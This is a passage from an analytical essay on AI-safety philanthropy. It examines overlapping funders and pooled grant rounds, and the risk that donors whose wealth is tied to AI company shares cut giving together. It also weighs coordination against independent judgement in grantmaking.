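Funders also support each other, as Coefficient Giving has done with Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 to Longview and $90,000 to Manifund. Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving includes a small budget for grants to others. Such grants can add decision-makers, who may choose projects that the original funder would have missed, but the money still comes from the same source. The recipient may have to close if the original funder withdraws.

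Some funders keep their money separate but share the decision. In late 2023, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute both funded a round with the same six recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The UK AISI's fund for alignment research pools money from several backers, including AISTOF and OpenAI, which supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A single rejection there denies an applicant the money that all these backers put into the fund.

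Donors can also overestimate how well they have spread their own gifts. Someone who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the risk fund run by Giving What We Can would have seemed to support three separate efforts, but the third fund relied entirely on the judgement of the other two.

### Fortunes that could fall together

Having two donors gives a laboratory good protection only if they are unlikely to stop giving at the same time. Suppose a laboratory gets half its income from each of two donors, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the laboratory has a 1% chance of losing all its income that year. If both donors depend on the same shares and always stop together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one donor.

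Moskovitz, Tallinn, Schmidt, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation have all owned part of an AI company. Funders that depend mainly on these five account for about 77% of the giving Manifund expects in 2026.

That percentage overstates the danger, because these fortunes are not only in AI shares. Moskovitz became rich by co-founding Facebook, and Schmidt made his money at Google. Tallinn kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency in 2020, which gave him money outside AI shares, though cryptocurrency and technology shares have sometimes fallen together. The OpenAI Foundation has much less protection, because nearly all its wealth is in one company.

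The field would lose about $467 million, or 25% of the 2026 total, if a crash in AI shares halved giving by the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund, and Coefficient Giving cut its own by a quarter. Organisations funded by several of these donors would lose money from all of them at once.

Donors whose wealth has little to do with AI would protect organisations better. The Packard Foundation, for example, was created long before the current AI companies. Small donors who live on ordinary salaries also help. Neither group gives enough to replace the donations from even one of the largest AI fortunes, but a small organisation might need only a few hundred thousand dollars from them to survive a bad year.

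### Coordination or independence?

If funders worked entirely alone, they would waste time repeating each other's investigations. One by Coefficient Giving takes about 20 hours of an applicant's time, so three similar ones would take 60. Each funder might also leave a funding gap, expecting the others to fill it, and none would know if another had caught an applicant lying. One commenter on *Lightcone Commons* had seen manipulative people get grants. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund often lack information that professional grantmakers already have about the same organisations, and the fund cannot really coordinate with other funders.

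The case for independence is strongest for unusual projects. Suppose each of three funders has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. The chance that all three reject it is 6.4% (0.4³) if they judge it independently, but 40% if they all rely on the same evaluation. Independent judgements also make it more likely that someone funds a harmful project, as with Manifund's regrantors, so independence is most useful where a bad grant would only waste money.

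Critics are also better protected when funders make decisions separately. A researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving's strategy is wrong can say so more easily if the next funder they apply to won't ask Coefficient Giving for a reference, but funders in a field this small often do ask.

Funders can get most of the benefits of both coordination and independent judgment by sharing facts early and opinions later. Every funder needs to know an applicant's budget, other grants and remaining money, and sharing these facts makes it less likely that one grant will accidentally displace another. Opinions of the applicant are more useful to other funders after they have formed their own. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to share their comments with each other, which helps them find mistakes but also lets the first confident opinion influence the rest. It could ask each evaluator to submit a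 first ranking before reading anyone else's, and then let them argue about the differences.
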